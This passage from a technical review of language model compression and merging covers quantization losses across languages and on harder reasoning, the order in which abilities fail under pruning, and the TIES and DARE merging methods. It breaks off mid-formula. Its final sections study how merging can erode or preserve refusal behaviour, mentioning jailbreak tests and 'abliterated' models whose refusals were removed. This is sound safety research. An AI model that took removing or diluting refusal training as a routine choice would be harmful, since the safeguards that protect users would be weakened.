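Marchisio and colleagues had native speakers compare answers from the 103-billion-parameter model before and after quantization. For Japanese, 4-bit group rounding lowered scores on automatic tests by 1.7% and human ratings by 16.0%. They conclude that automatic tests severely underestimate the damage, but the two figures use different scales. A human rating of −16% means that the quantized model won 42% of the comparisons instead of the expected 50%, and a judge can prefer one answer even when the difference is slight. Each language had only 150 prompts, so the win rate has a standard error of about four points. On these harder prompts, languages with Latin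 script lost 10.6% and the others 10.3%, so the gap between scripts disappeared.

Accuracy tests can also miss a change in the language a model reasons in, which users would notice at once. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, told models to reason in the language of the question and checked whether they did. Rounding DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to 4 bits with AutoRound lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points, averaged over eight languages, but the model kept to the requested language 6.8 points less often. With OLMo-3-7B-Think and GPTQ, accuracy fell by 2.3 points, while the model kept to the requested language 4.3 points more often.

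There is good evidence that small models rounded to 3 bits lose more ability in other languages than in English. The evidence is mixed for larger models at 4 bits. No study here shows that the loss is equal across languages.

### Harder problems lose more

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested such models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, most of them distilled from DeepSeek-R1. With the best method for each setting, storing weights, layer inputs and the cache with 8 bits lowered the distilled Qwen models' scores by less than one point on average. Storing only the weights with 4 bits lowered scores by 1.4 points in the smallest model and 0.8 points in the one with 32 billion parameters. With 3-bit weights, the smallest model lost more than 10 points and the 32-billion-parameter model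 lost about 3.

The loss was much larger on harder tasks. When Liu and colleagues quantized the 7-billion-parameter model to 3 bits with AWQ, it lost 2.4 points on GSM8K's school problems and 4.8 points on MATH-500, a mix of easier and harder competition problems. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), it lost 15 points.

They suggest that rounding errors accumulate over a long solution. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) found that the same model, unquantized, wrote about 1,900 tokens per problem on GSM8K and 12,700 on AIME, nearly seven times as many. But the 15-point loss on AIME was a third of the model's original score, while the loss on GSM8K was under 3% of its original score. The relative loss was thirteen times as large on AIME, so length is probably not the whole explanation.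 A model is also less sure of its steps on hard problems, and small disturbances change uncertain choices most easily, as Dutta and colleagues found with multiple-choice answers.

The way a model learned to reason may also affect how much it loses. QwQ-32B, which learned through reinforcement learning, lost 15 points on AIME under 3-bit rounding, while the distilled Qwen model of the same size lost 10. Liu and colleagues think distilled models may have more robust internal representations, but a single pair of models is weak evidence for that.

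A heavily quantized model can still be the best use of limited memory. The 32-billion-parameter models at 3 bits take up about as much memory as the 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, but scored about 17 points higher on a programming test.

### Lost ability or failure to stop?

Liu and colleagues found that mild quantization left the length of a model's reasoning almost unchanged, while 3-bit quantization made it longer, especially in small models. Lotfi and colleagues studied this effect more closely in the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen model. When they quantized it to 3 bits with AWQ, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 85.6% to 47.0%, and its average reasoning length rose from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens.

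One problem was to find the largest eight-digit binary number. The original model answered 255. The quantized model also worked out 255, but then raised the possibility that "eight-digit" might mean something else and never finished.

Lotfi and colleagues use "overthinking" to describe a model reaching the right answer and then failing to give it. They used GPT-5 to count these cases, after adjusting its instructions until it agreed with human labels more than 95% of the time. The original model made 72 errors on the 500 problems, and 19 of them were overthinking. The quantized model made 265 errors, and 139 of them (52%) were overthinking.

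Overthinking doesn't explain all of the extra errors. Errors of other kinds, such as wrong plans and arithmetic slips, rose from 53 to 126. Even if the quantized model had stopped every time it reached the right answer, it would have solved only 74.8% of the problems. A correct intermediate answer also doesn't always prove that the model could solve the problem, because a model that writes 23,000 tokens may try several answers and must also recognise which one is right.

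To find out where the overthinking comes from, the researchers gave the original and quantized models the same partial solutions and compared their probabilities for the next token. The probabilities differed most at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and least at digits and mathematical symbols. They also differed most where the original model was already uncertain. At such points, rounding errors can make the model start a new line of thought when it would otherwise have continued or stopped.

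They then tested this explanation by making the words less likely. Before a model picks a token, it gives every token $v$ a score $z(v)$, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Lotfi and colleagues subtracted a fixed penalty $\lambda$ from the scores of 50 words that express hesitation:

$$z'(v) = z(v) - \lambda$$

The penalties tested ranged from 0.5 to 4. At the sampling temperature of 0.6, which magnifies differences between scores, they cut a word's odds relative to unpenalised words by a factor of about 2.3 to 790. The best setting raised the quantized model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.0% to 61.2% without changing its weights. Its reasoning shrank to 12,900 tokens, and errors from overthinking fell from 139 to 58.

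Penalising 50 random words had almost no effect. Penalising the words on which the two models agreed most, largely mathematical symbols, lowered average accuracy by up to 9.5 points. The improvement therefore came specifically from discouraging hesitation. Since the penalty adds no mathematical knowledge, the quantized model must still have had the ability to solve the problems it regained, which make up a little over a third of those it had lost.

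This result is much stronger for the smallest model than for the others. The table gives average accuracy over five tests of maths, science and programming, with the penalty that worked best in each case.

| Model | 16 bits | 16 bits with penalty | 3-bit AWQ | 3-bit AWQ with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 48.5% | 50.7% | 29.0% | 35.2% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 63.5% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 57.5% |
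| Distilled Llama, 8B | 61.3% | 62.1% | 46.8% | 47.6% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 70.7% | 74.1% | 66.7% | 67.4% |
| QwQ, 32B | 79.0% | 80.7% | 72.9% | 73.7% |

Unquantized models overthink too, and the penalty helped three of the four larger models more before quantization than after. Its measured benefit is also somewhat inflated, because Lotfi and colleagues chose the penalty's strength by accuracy on the same tests. In the distilled Llama model, 3-bit rounding lowered the score by 14.5 points, and the penalty recovered only 0.8 of them.

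The smallest model's collapse also depended on the rounding method. With GPTQ at the same 3 bits, it still scored 71.6% on MATH-500, and its reasoning became only a third longer. The calibration text may partly explain the difference, since Lotfi and colleagues calibrated GPTQ on worked solutions to maths problems and AWQ on general text.

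## Do abilities fail in a predictable order under compression?

Researchers disagree about what a compressed model loses first. Most of the evidence concerns pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero. The share set to zero is called the sparsity. Two common methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, run sample text through the model to choose which weights to remove. Wanda removes small weights that receive small inputs, and SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate.

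Two pruning studies from 2023 found that models lose fact recall before they lose the ability to use information in the prompt. *Compressing LLMs* (Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues, 2023) found that Vicuna chat models got sharply worse at short factual questions beyond about 25% to 35% sparsity, but still answered well at 50% or more when the prompt included a relevant document. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) found that accuracy had fallen by 5% relative to the unpruned model at 30% sparsity for fact recall, and at 60% for learning a pattern from examples in the prompt.

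By contrast, *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) found that compression damages reasoning more than knowledge. After pruning with Wanda removed half the weights of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the model kept 84% of its original score on knowledge tests and 40% of its original score on reasoning tests. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 compression methods on three models and found that the models kept more of their original accuracy on questions about obscure subjects than on questions about famous ones.

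These studies differ in the damage, the tasks and the scoring. In UniComp, the knowledge tests were multiple choice, while two of the three reasoning tests required written solutions. The third, GPQA Diamond, offers four options, and von Rad and colleagues think this format is why its score fell only from 33.3% to 23.3%. But guessing gives 25%, so the pruned model had lost its whole advantage over chance. Guessing also inflates the knowledge scores. The model kept 25% of its score on GSM8K's written maths problems and 66% of its raw MMLU score, but the MMLU figure drops to 43% when corrected for guessing.

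Jin and colleagues avoided part of this problem by scoring questions the same way with and without a supporting document. On TriviaQA, adding the document raised the tolerable sparsity from 30% to 50%, and a difference in format cannot explain that increase.

### One strength for the damage, one fragility for each task

Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, varied the damage, the task and the answer format separately. They tested eight instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four kinds of damage were random: adding noise to the weights, setting weights to zero, switching off neurons and removing layers. The other three were Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ quantization.

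The 16 tasks all had short answers. They included adding two-digit numbers, naming capital cities, copying a nonsense word, looking up a code in the prompt, and answering questions from nine benchmarks. Before each test, the researchers wrote down their prediction and the threshold for passing.

They measured the share of a model's above-chance score that remained after damage. If $a(0)$ is the intact model's accuracy, $a(d)$ its accuracy after damage $d$, and $\kappa$ the accuracy from guessing, this share is

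$$c(d) = \frac{a(d)-\kappa}{a(0)-\kappa} \approx e^{-n\,h(d)}$$

The strength $h(d)$ depends on the damage and is the same for every task. The fragility exponent $n$ belongs to one task in one answer format. Take a robust task with $n = 0.5$ and a fragile one with $n = 2$:

| Strength of damage | Robust task keeps | Fragile task keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 37% |
| 1.0 | 61% | 14% |

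Suppose the robust task has four options and the intact model scores 85%, which is 60 points above chance. At a strength of 0.5, the model keeps 78% of those points, so its accuracy falls to 72%. If the fragile task requires a written answer that can't be guessed, and the intact model scores 80%, its accuracy falls to 29% at the same strength. Pruning and rounding may reach that strength at very different settings, but they will cause the same losses if the exponents are the same for both.

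Wang and Bagci therefore tested whether different kinds of damage give tasks the same relative fragility. Within a model, the typical correlation between two kinds of random damage was 0.90, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The correlation between the three compression methods and random damage was almost as high, at 0.875, even though these methods use sample text to limit the damage and could have protected some tasks more than others. Without the three most robust tasks and the most fragile one, the correlation was still 0.73, so a few extreme tasks do not account for the result.

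The order also held across models pruned with Wanda or SparseGPT, with correlations above 0.92. But much of the damage was heavier than a developer would accept in a released model. When models kept at least 85% of their ability, the predicted order matched the actual losses less closely, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.65.

### Narrow margins fail early

The best predictor of how early a task failed was the uncompressed model's answer margin, the average gap in log-probability between the right answer and the most probable wrong one. Tasks with smaller margins failed earlier in every model, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.73. Accuracy before compression was a weaker predictor in six of seven models, so task difficulty alone doesn't explain the order of failure.

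Dutta and colleagues had already found that quantization changes answers most easily where the gap between a model's top two choices is narrow. Wang and Bagci turn this idea into a formula. Suppose damage shifts an answer's margin $m$ by a random amount of typical size $\sigma$. The answer stays right as long as the shift does not cancel the margin, so its chance of survival depends only on the ratio $m/\sigma$. The exponential model also requires the loss to separate into one factor for the task and one for the damage. Only a power law meets both conditions:

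$$n \propto \mu^{-\beta}, \qquad h \propto \sigma^{\beta}$$

Here $\mu$ is the task's typical margin. The median estimate of $\beta$ was 1.95, but estimates for individual models ranged from 0.74 to 3.07, and the researchers fitted them to data they had already seen. With $\beta = 2$, a task with half the margin has four times the fragility, which is the difference between the two tasks in the table.

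Models' internal *features*, which are patterns in their internal state that respond to particular kinds of content, provide similar evidence. According to *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026), when pruning and quantization harm performance equally, they damage largely the same features, and features with weak signals are the most vulnerable.

Margins also explain why knowledge has no single place in the order, and why a study can find it robust or fragile depending on which facts it tests. Naming the capitals of well-known countries had one of the four largest margins in every model and was among the last abilities to fail. MMLU's knowledge questions had middling margins and were more fragile than the average task.

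### Writing an answer fails before choosing it

Wang and Bagci posed every task in four formats. In the choice format, they compared the probabilities the model gave to a few possible answers. In the other three, the model had to write the answer alone, put it in a JSON template (a standard way of labelling data), or write it twice, separated by a comma. The table gives each format's typical fragility under compression relative to the choice format. The last column shows the share of its score that each format would keep, calculated from these figures, when the choice format keeps 80%.

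| Format | Relative fragility | Score kept |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among answers | 1 | 80% |
| Writing the answer alone | 1.4 | 73% |
| Writing it in JSON | 2.1 | 63% |
| Writing it twice | 6.5 | 23% |

Much of the loss in the last two formats comes from failure to follow the template. At intermediate damage, 83% of the errors in the twice-written format were responses that broke the template, and 79% of those still contained the right answer, though a strict grader would count them as lost ability. When the researchers ignored the template and checked only for the right answer, writing an answer was still more fragile than choosing one in all eight models.

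That advantage depends partly on the correction for guessing. A model that writes the letter of a listed option can be right by luck, as can one that chooses. When Wang and Bagci set the chance level of every written answer to zero, choosing was more robust than writing the answer alone in only five models, fewer than the seven their test required. They also could not explain why writing an answer twice fails before JSON does, even though JSON has more template to get right. Four attempts to predict this from the intact model's confidence failed or succeeded only in part.

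The format effect helps explain the disagreement between earlier studies. In UniComp, it favoured the multiple-choice knowledge tests over the written reasoning tests. Jaiswal and colleagues likewise saw a gentler decline on MMLU than on written factual questions, which they attribute to the model selecting an answer instead of producing one.

Wang and Bagci also audited 20 earlier studies and could recompute 13 rankings of tasks by fragility. Nine of these shrank, vanished or reversed when they corrected for chance or compared tasks within one format. For example, Marchisio and colleagues found that quantization harms maths most, but this result disappeared in three of five settings. Liu and colleagues found that models fail on harder maths problems first, and this result held because the problems shared a format. But the audit did not include any of the four conflicting studies described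 at the start of this section, so the explanation for their disagreement is plausible but untested.

### Do compressed models lose rare facts first?

Wang and Bagci found that, within a task, facts with rare answers fail first. They counted how often each country and its capital appear together in Dolma, a public collection of training text. Among capitals the intact model knew, this count had a typical correlation of 0.42 with how well a fact survived damage. For science questions with written answers, the correlation between the answer's frequency and survival was 0.38. For codes that the model only had to find in the prompt, the correlation was 0.08, which suggests that frequency matters for recall and not just for writing an answer.

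Wu's team found that compression spared obscure facts, but they had grouped questions by the popularity of the subject. For questions about capitals, the capital's frequency predicted whether a fact survived compression even when the country's frequency was held constant (correlations of 0.48 to 0.70). The country's frequency had almost no effect once the capital's was held constant.

A model can sometimes answer a question about an obscure subject correctly by guessing a common answer, such as "France" when asked which country a little-known French village is in. Damage makes such guesses more likely. When damaged models chose a wrong answer, they picked the most frequent of the three wrong options 48% to 62% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

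This could make obscure facts seem robust even if compression destroyed the same share of real knowledge everywhere. Suppose a model correctly answers 10% of questions about obscure subjects and 50% of questions about famous ones. Half of the correct answers about obscure subjects come from common defaults, compared with a tenth of those about famous subjects. If compression destroys half of the real knowledge and leaves the defaults intact, accuracy falls from 10% to 7.5% on obscure subjects and from 50% to 27.5% on famous ones. The model therefore keeps 75% of its original accuracy on obscure subjects but only 55% on famous ones.

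Wang and Bagci add that Wu and colleagues did not limit their comparison to facts the intact model knew. This criticism is only partly fair, because Wu and colleagues also report how many previously correct answers became wrong. When they removed 5% of one model's layers, 19.1% of the previously correct answers about obscure subjects became wrong, compared with 38% to 40% for other subjects. Default answers that happened to be right would also count as previously correct, so they could still explain the difference, but nobody has reanalysed the data to check. The pattern was also less consistent on a second set of questions.

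Other studies support the view that compression removes rare knowledge first. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) rounded the inputs to each layer of four models to 4 bits. They roughly estimated how widely known each fact was by counting how many other models could answer a question about it. Each model lost 43% to 51% of the facts that no other model knew. Of the facts that all the others knew, the smallest model lost 19% and the other three lost only 6% to 9%. In *ACE-Compression* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026), broad academic knowledge usually survived better than knowledge about particular roles and characters, especially under pruning.

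The subject's popularity may still matter in some models. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) tested a model that, unlike ordinary models, keeps part of its knowledge in a lookup table. Compressing the table to 1 bit per value lowered accuracy by 6.24 points on the rarest quarter of subjects and 1.51 points on the most popular. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) found the same tendency among facts that the model got right before compression. In these models, the words of the question select the table entries, so a rare subject may depend on entries that few other facts use.

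Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) found in *How Pruning Reshapes Features* that rarely active features survive pruning better than frequently active ones. This appears to be a counterexample, but how often a feature is active is a different measure from how often a fact appeared in training, and a feature's survival did not predict how much it mattered to the model's behaviour.

Margins are much less useful for predicting the loss of single facts than of whole tasks. In Wang and Bagci's experiments, an intact model's margin on a fact correlated at only about 0.1 with whether the fact survived compression when the model had to write the answer. Whether the fact survived random damage was a much better predictor, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.71. Sathyanarayanan and Xu likewise found that a model's confidence in a fact added little predictive value once they knew how many other models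 could recall it. Rare facts may be stored less robustly in a way that does not show in the model's probabilities.

### Where the predictions fail

Wang and Bagci used a compressed model's results on four tasks to predict how much accuracy it would keep on twelve others. They estimated the strength of the damage from the four tasks and combined it with fragility exponents measured under random damage. The typical error was 11 to 12 percentage points, compared with 20 to 21 when they assumed that every ability declines equally. The error exceeded their preregistered limit of 10 points, though two random runs of the same damage also differed by about 12. Exponents from other model families worked almost as well as the model's own, so a developer could make a rough forecast without damaging the original model dozens of times.

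Under GPTQ, the order held within each model but not across models, where the typical correlation was 0.095, based on only six pairs of models with a few quantization settings each. Borrowed exponents still predicted accuracy under GPTQ with an error of about 12 points, partly because they include the effect of the answer format. The order of tasks under GPTQ may vary between models, or there may be too little data to detect a common order.

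The order also did not hold for long answers. In four models, the researchers compared random noise with Wanda on written maths reasoning, programming, instruction following and calling software functions. Only 10 of the 16 combinations of task and model kept roughly the same position in the order, fewer than the required 12. In three of the four models, maths reasoning was more fragile relative to the other tasks under Wanda than under noise. Differences in format therefore do not fully explain UniComp's finding that pruning hurts reasoning most.

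Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, found that maths, code and question answering declined in no fixed order across twelve public models. This suggests that an order based on the accuracy of short answers cannot serve as a general ranking of abilities. It does not directly contradict such an order, because they measured the probability that compressed models assigned to reference answers, including whole programs.

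Wang and Bagci's results do not show whether refusal of harmful requests would fail earlier or later than other abilities, because none of the 16 short tasks or four long ones tested it. Comparing refusal with multiple-choice scores would also make it hard to separate the effect of the behaviour from that of the answer format, since a model has to write out a refusal.

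## Why do merged models lose skills their parents had?

Merging combines several fine-tuned models, such as one trained on maths and one trained on code, into a single model of the same size that is meant to have both skills. It needs no training data and little computing power. But the merged model is often worse at each skill than the model fine-tuned for it.

### Adding and averaging task vectors

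The usual methods need parents with a common ancestor. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, describe what each parent learned by its task vector $\tau_i$. To merge $n$ parents with weights $\theta_1$ to $\theta_n$, they add the task vectors to the ancestor's weights $\theta_0$:

$$\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0, \qquad \theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tau_i$$

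The scaling factor $\lambda$ is chosen by testing several values on held-out data. Averaging the weights of $n$ parents is the special case $\lambda = 1/n$. In an average of eight parents, a change that only one parent made therefore shrinks to an eighth of its size.

Ilharco and colleagues tested merging by addition on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using eight image classification tasks. Merges of two parents kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%. However, the original CLIP models already reached roughly 54% to 69% of the specialists' accuracy without fine-tuning, depending on their size. The best merge of eight therefore kept about 70% to 80% of the accuracy that fine-tuning had added.

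Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, attribute the success of adding task vectors to weight disentanglement, meaning that each vector changes the model's behaviour on its own task but not on others. Ilharco and colleagues also found that task vectors for different tasks are nearly at right angles, so overall they barely reinforce or cancel each other, though they can still conflict at individual weights.

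### When parents change the same weight

Suppose fine-tuning raised a weight by 0.9 in a maths model, raised it by 0.1 in a law model and lowered it by 0.8 in a code model. The average change is

$$\frac{0.9 + 0.1 - 0.8}{3} \approx +0.07$$

The merged model keeps this weight almost where the ancestor had it, which suits neither maths nor code.

*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method designed to prevent this. TIES first trims each task vector, keeping only its largest changes (typically the top 20%) and setting the rest to zero. If 0.1 is small compared with the law model's other changes, it is set to zero. For each weight, TIES then adds the remaining changes and takes the sign of the total. Here $0.9 - 0.8 = +0.1$, so the sign is positive. Finally, it averages only the changes with that sign, ignoring zeros. This gives +0.9, which keeps the maths model's change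 in full and discards the code model's. A small difference can reverse the outcome. If the code model had lowered the weight by 1.0, TIES would have kept −1.0 and dropped the maths model's change.

Yadav and colleagues found that a parent performs about as well after trimming all but the largest fifth of its changes. Choosing the wrong sign does more harm. In one experiment, they merged eleven specialists, each a small set of scaling factors trained in place of the full model's weights. The specialists averaged 71.4% and the TIES merge 66.4%. When the researchers took the signs from a model trained on all eleven tasks together, the merge rose to 72.0%. Getting those signs required the joint training that merging is supposed to avoid, but the result suggests that sign conflicts caused most of the loss.

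Limited model capacity does not explain the loss either. The older language model T5-large scored 88.1% when trained jointly on seven tasks, close to the 88.8% average of specialists fine-tuned on each task. One model of this size can therefore hold all seven skills. Merging the specialists gave lower scores: 59.6% from averaging their weights, 73.3% from addition and 76.9% from TIES.

### Dropping changes at random

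DARE, a method from Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, thins out each task vector before merging. It sets each change to zero with probability $p$ and divides the remaining ones by $1-p$:

$$\hat{\delta} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p \\ \delta/(1-p) & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}$$

With $p = 0.9$, a change of 0.002 becomes 0.02 one time in ten and zero otherwise, so its average is still 0.002. A layer adds up thousands of weighted inputs, and most of the random errors cancel in the sum. When two parents change the same weight, both changes survive only 1% of the time.

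But this does not resolve the conflict between the maths and code models. DARE preserves every change on average, so adding the thinned task vectors has the same average effect on a layer's output as adding the full ones. Opposing changes still counteract each other, though mostly through different weights. DARE should therefore make little difference when task vectors are simply added. It should also fail when changes are large, because the random error grows in proportion to them. For a change $\delta$, the error has a standard deviation of $\delta\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, which is three times the change when $p = 0.9$.

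Yu and colleagues' results support both predictions. They merged versions of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 that had been fine-tuned for instruction following, maths and code. The table shows the merged models' accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Before merging, the maths parent scored 64.2% and the instruction parent 2.2%.

| Parents | Addition | Addition with DARE | TIES | TIES with DARE |
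|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and maths | 66.3% | 66.3% | 15.8% | 36.2% |
| Maths and code | 64.7% | 65.1% | 63.2% | 64.8% |
| All three | 58.5% | 56.5% | 62.6% | 58.0% |

Applying DARE before merging by addition changed the results by at most two points. To test how large the changes from fine-tuning could be, Yu and colleagues used WizardCoder, a fine-tuned version of Code Llama, which is itself Llama 2 with much additional training on code. WizardCoder's weights usually differed from Code Llama's by less than 0.0002. They often differed from Llama 2's by more than 0.01, and dropping just 10% of the differences from Llama 2 lowered WizardCoder's score on a programming test from 63.4% to zero. DARE is therefore a poor choice when the parents have been trained heavily since their common ancestor.

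The table also shows that a skill from only one parent can survive merging. Addition preserved the maths skill completely in both pairs, perhaps because $\lambda$ could be as high as 1, which leaves each parent's changes at full size. But the merge of the maths and code parents lost much of the coding skill, solving only 8.5% of the problems on the same programming test, compared with 23.8% for the code parent. The first row shows that TIES can do worse than addition, even though it is designed to protect such skills.

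Yadav and colleagues' measurements show why averaging puts these skills at risk. When a weight mattered to only one parent, its averaged change was often small, because the other parents contributed values near zero. Weights that mattered to several parents kept larger changes, so averaging favours what the parents have in common.

### More parents and larger parents

Whether adding more parents helps depends on which tasks a study counts. Ilharco and colleagues averaged scores over all eight of their tasks, including those that no parent in the merge specialized in, and the average rose with every parent added. Yadav and colleagues counted only the tasks of the parents in the merge, and scores fell as the number of parents grew.

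*What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (Yadav, Vu and colleagues, 2024), the largest early study, also used this stricter measure. It merged two to eight specialists based on Google's PaLM-2 models, with 1 to 64 billion parameters. A score of 1 means the merged model matches the specialist for each task. At 8 billion parameters, going from two parents to eight lowered the score from 0.66 to 0.39 when the ancestor was a plain base model, but only from 0.91 to 0.86 when the ancestor had already been instruction-tuned.

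Part of this advantage may come from skills the instruction-tuned ancestor already had. For example, if the ancestor alone scored 0.80, a merge scoring 0.86 would have kept only 30% of the skill the specialists had added. The researchers instead suggest that instruction tuning separates skills more cleanly in the weights.

Larger models generally lost less in these experiments. When the models had 64 billion parameters and an instruction-tuned ancestor, averaging, addition, TIES, and DARE combined with TIES all performed about equally well. Merged models usually beat their ancestor on tasks that none of the parents had trained on, so merging can improve general ability while weakening the parents' specialised skills.

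*Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters with up to nine parents, and its results support the idea that larger models merge better. With nine parents, the average prediction loss was 0.739 for the smallest model and 0.430 for the largest. This comparison alone is weak evidence, since larger models have a lower loss even without merging. The study also found that larger models need fewer parents to get close to their best possible merge. Six of the nine parents were enough for 90% of the improvement.

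### Do merges beat their best parent?

Public models are a harder test of merging than specialists that one team trained to be merged. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) took four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and collected twelve public derivatives of each. The study merged 2 to 12 of these at a time using six methods, and averaged the results over 16 general benchmarks.

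Most of the parents had already lost some ability before they were merged. On average, they scored 1.1 points below their ancestor, and only a quarter scored above it. Adding the task vectors of all twelve parents to the ancestor produced a model that scored 1.0 point above it. TIES gained only 0.1 points, but Hitit and colleagues applied just a tenth of its merged change, a setting they chose after trying others. Two newer methods that moved the weights much further from the ancestor lost 2.4 and 5.4 points.

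Hitit and colleagues also report that addition beat the best single parent in three of the four model families. In the fourth, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, a merge of all twelve parents scored 0.6 points below the best parent. But the scores they give for the best parents cannot be right, because they list between 17% and 75% of the individual parents as scoring higher. For the smaller Qwen model, the supposed best parent scored 54.5%, less than the ancestor's 55.3%, although a quarter of the parents beat the ancestor. The best parents must have scored higher than reported, so it is unclear how many merges beat them.

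These averages also reveal little about specialised skills. One Llama parent, for example, was trained to evaluate business offers from the television show *Shark Tank*, which none of the 16 benchmarks would test. In a separate experiment, Hitit and colleagues merged maths and medical models, and the result was nearly as good in each field as a merge of models from that field alone. Clearly distinct skills may therefore combine well, but because the baselines were also merged models, the comparison would not show any loss already caused by merging within one field.

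*The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* tested sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and found that a merged model's text can degenerate even when its overall performance seems to improve.

### Parents that moved too far

Models that are better at their own specialties can produce a worse merged model. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) varied how long the parents trained, relative to a reference duration beyond which they began to overfit. Averaging 4-billion-parameter models gave a maths score of 64.8% when the parents had trained for a quarter of the reference duration, but 20.3% when they had trained for five times the reference duration. Merges of 0.8-billion-parameter models lost nearly all their maths ability by three times the reference duration. Overfitting may have harmed the parents themselves, so merging may not explain the whole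 decline.

Methods that discard part of each task vector were less harmed by long training, especially in larger models. According to the study, extra training moves a limited set of weights further from the ancestor, and the parents' changes to those weights are more likely to conflict in a small model.

Parents can also differ greatly in how far fine-tuning moved their weights, as Harmon and colleagues' measurements of task vectors showed. When a merge combines a short task vector with a long one, the long one contributes most of the change. TIES adds to this imbalance because it chooses each parameter's sign by magnitude, which favours the longer vector.

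### What happens to refusals?

Hasan Hammoud and colleagues showed in a 2024 paper, subtitled "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise safety, according to *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026).

The arithmetic of merging suggests one way a merged model could lose a parent's refusal behavior. Suppose the common ancestor refuses dangerous requests, and a weight that supports refusal is unchanged in a well-behaved parent but 0.8 lower in a badly behaved one. Averaging the two changes gives −0.4, but TIES keeps the full −0.8 because it leaves zeros out of the average. This rule helps preserve a skill that only one parent learned, but it would also preserve damage found in only one parent. If the ancestor never refused, however, refusal is a skill that only the well-behaved parent learned, and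 merging can dilute it like any other.

Choudhary and colleagues tested a case closer to the latter. They started from the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 chat model, which refused 28.7% of jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. They trained one parent on about 262,000 examples to refuse such prompts, and another on about 9,000 examples to grade medical prompts for harm on a four-level scale. The grading parent refused almost no jailbreaks. The researchers then repeated the experiment with only 9,000 examples for the refusing parent.

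| Model | Correct grades | Jailbreaks refused | Correct grades, equal data | Jailbreaks refused, equal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading parent | 77.0% | 0.8% | 77.0% | 0.8% |
| Refusing parent | 0.8% | 88.0% | 0.4% | 77.0% |
| Average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 10.5% | 58.8% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 0.4% | 69.2% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 20.0% | 29.2% |

In the original experiment, the merged model kept the refusal skill, but its grading skill collapsed. The parents' task vectors were almost exactly at right angles, so they did not oppose each other overall. But the refusing parent's vector was four to five times as long in every layer, and where the two parents' signs conflicted, the merge used the refusing parent's sign 73.5% of the time. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that the difference in size caused the collapse.

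With equal data, the refusing parent's large changes became much rarer, and merging reduced refusal, as expected. Averaging now lowered it by 18 points. DARE and TIES lowered it to about the original Gemma model's level, undoing the effect of the refusal training. Grading still did not recover under averaging or TIES, so the data imbalance cannot be the whole explanation. Averaging halves both parents' changes, and grading may need more than half of its change to work. Mixing the grading parent with only the original model would have tested this.

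It is also doubtful that the merged models lost the ability to recognise harm. All the merges scored below the 25% or so expected from guessing randomly among four grades. The original Gemma model scored 0.3%, presumably because it seldom answered with a grade. The merged models may likewise have refused or answered in some other form instead of giving a grade. Comparing the probabilities they assigned to the four grades would show whether any of the skill remained.

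The high refusal rates extended to harmless prompts. In the original experiment, the merged models refused between 19% and 27% of them, compared with 7% for the original model. The study covers one small model and one pair of parents, and all its merges gave the parents equal weight. Still, in this case refusal clearly survived a merge better than another skill did, and the amount of training data and the merging method could reverse that order.

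Some researchers use merging to protect refusals. *SafeMERGE* merges a layer of a fine-tuned model with the corresponding layer of a safety-aligned model only if the fine-tuned layer has moved away from safe behaviour.

Studies of general ability can easily miss how merging affects a model's refusals. Hitit and colleagues merged four groups of public models, and each group included at least one "abliterated" model, whose makers had removed its tendency to refuse requests. None of their 16 benchmarks measures refusal, so merged models that gained a point on average may have become less safe without anyone noticing.

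## Can blending a model back toward its parent restore what it lost?

A developer who has both a parent and its fine-tuned derivative can try to repair the derivative without any training, by moving its weights part of the way back. This is merging with a single task vector. If $\theta_{\text{parent}}$ and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ are the weights before and after fine-tuning, the blend is

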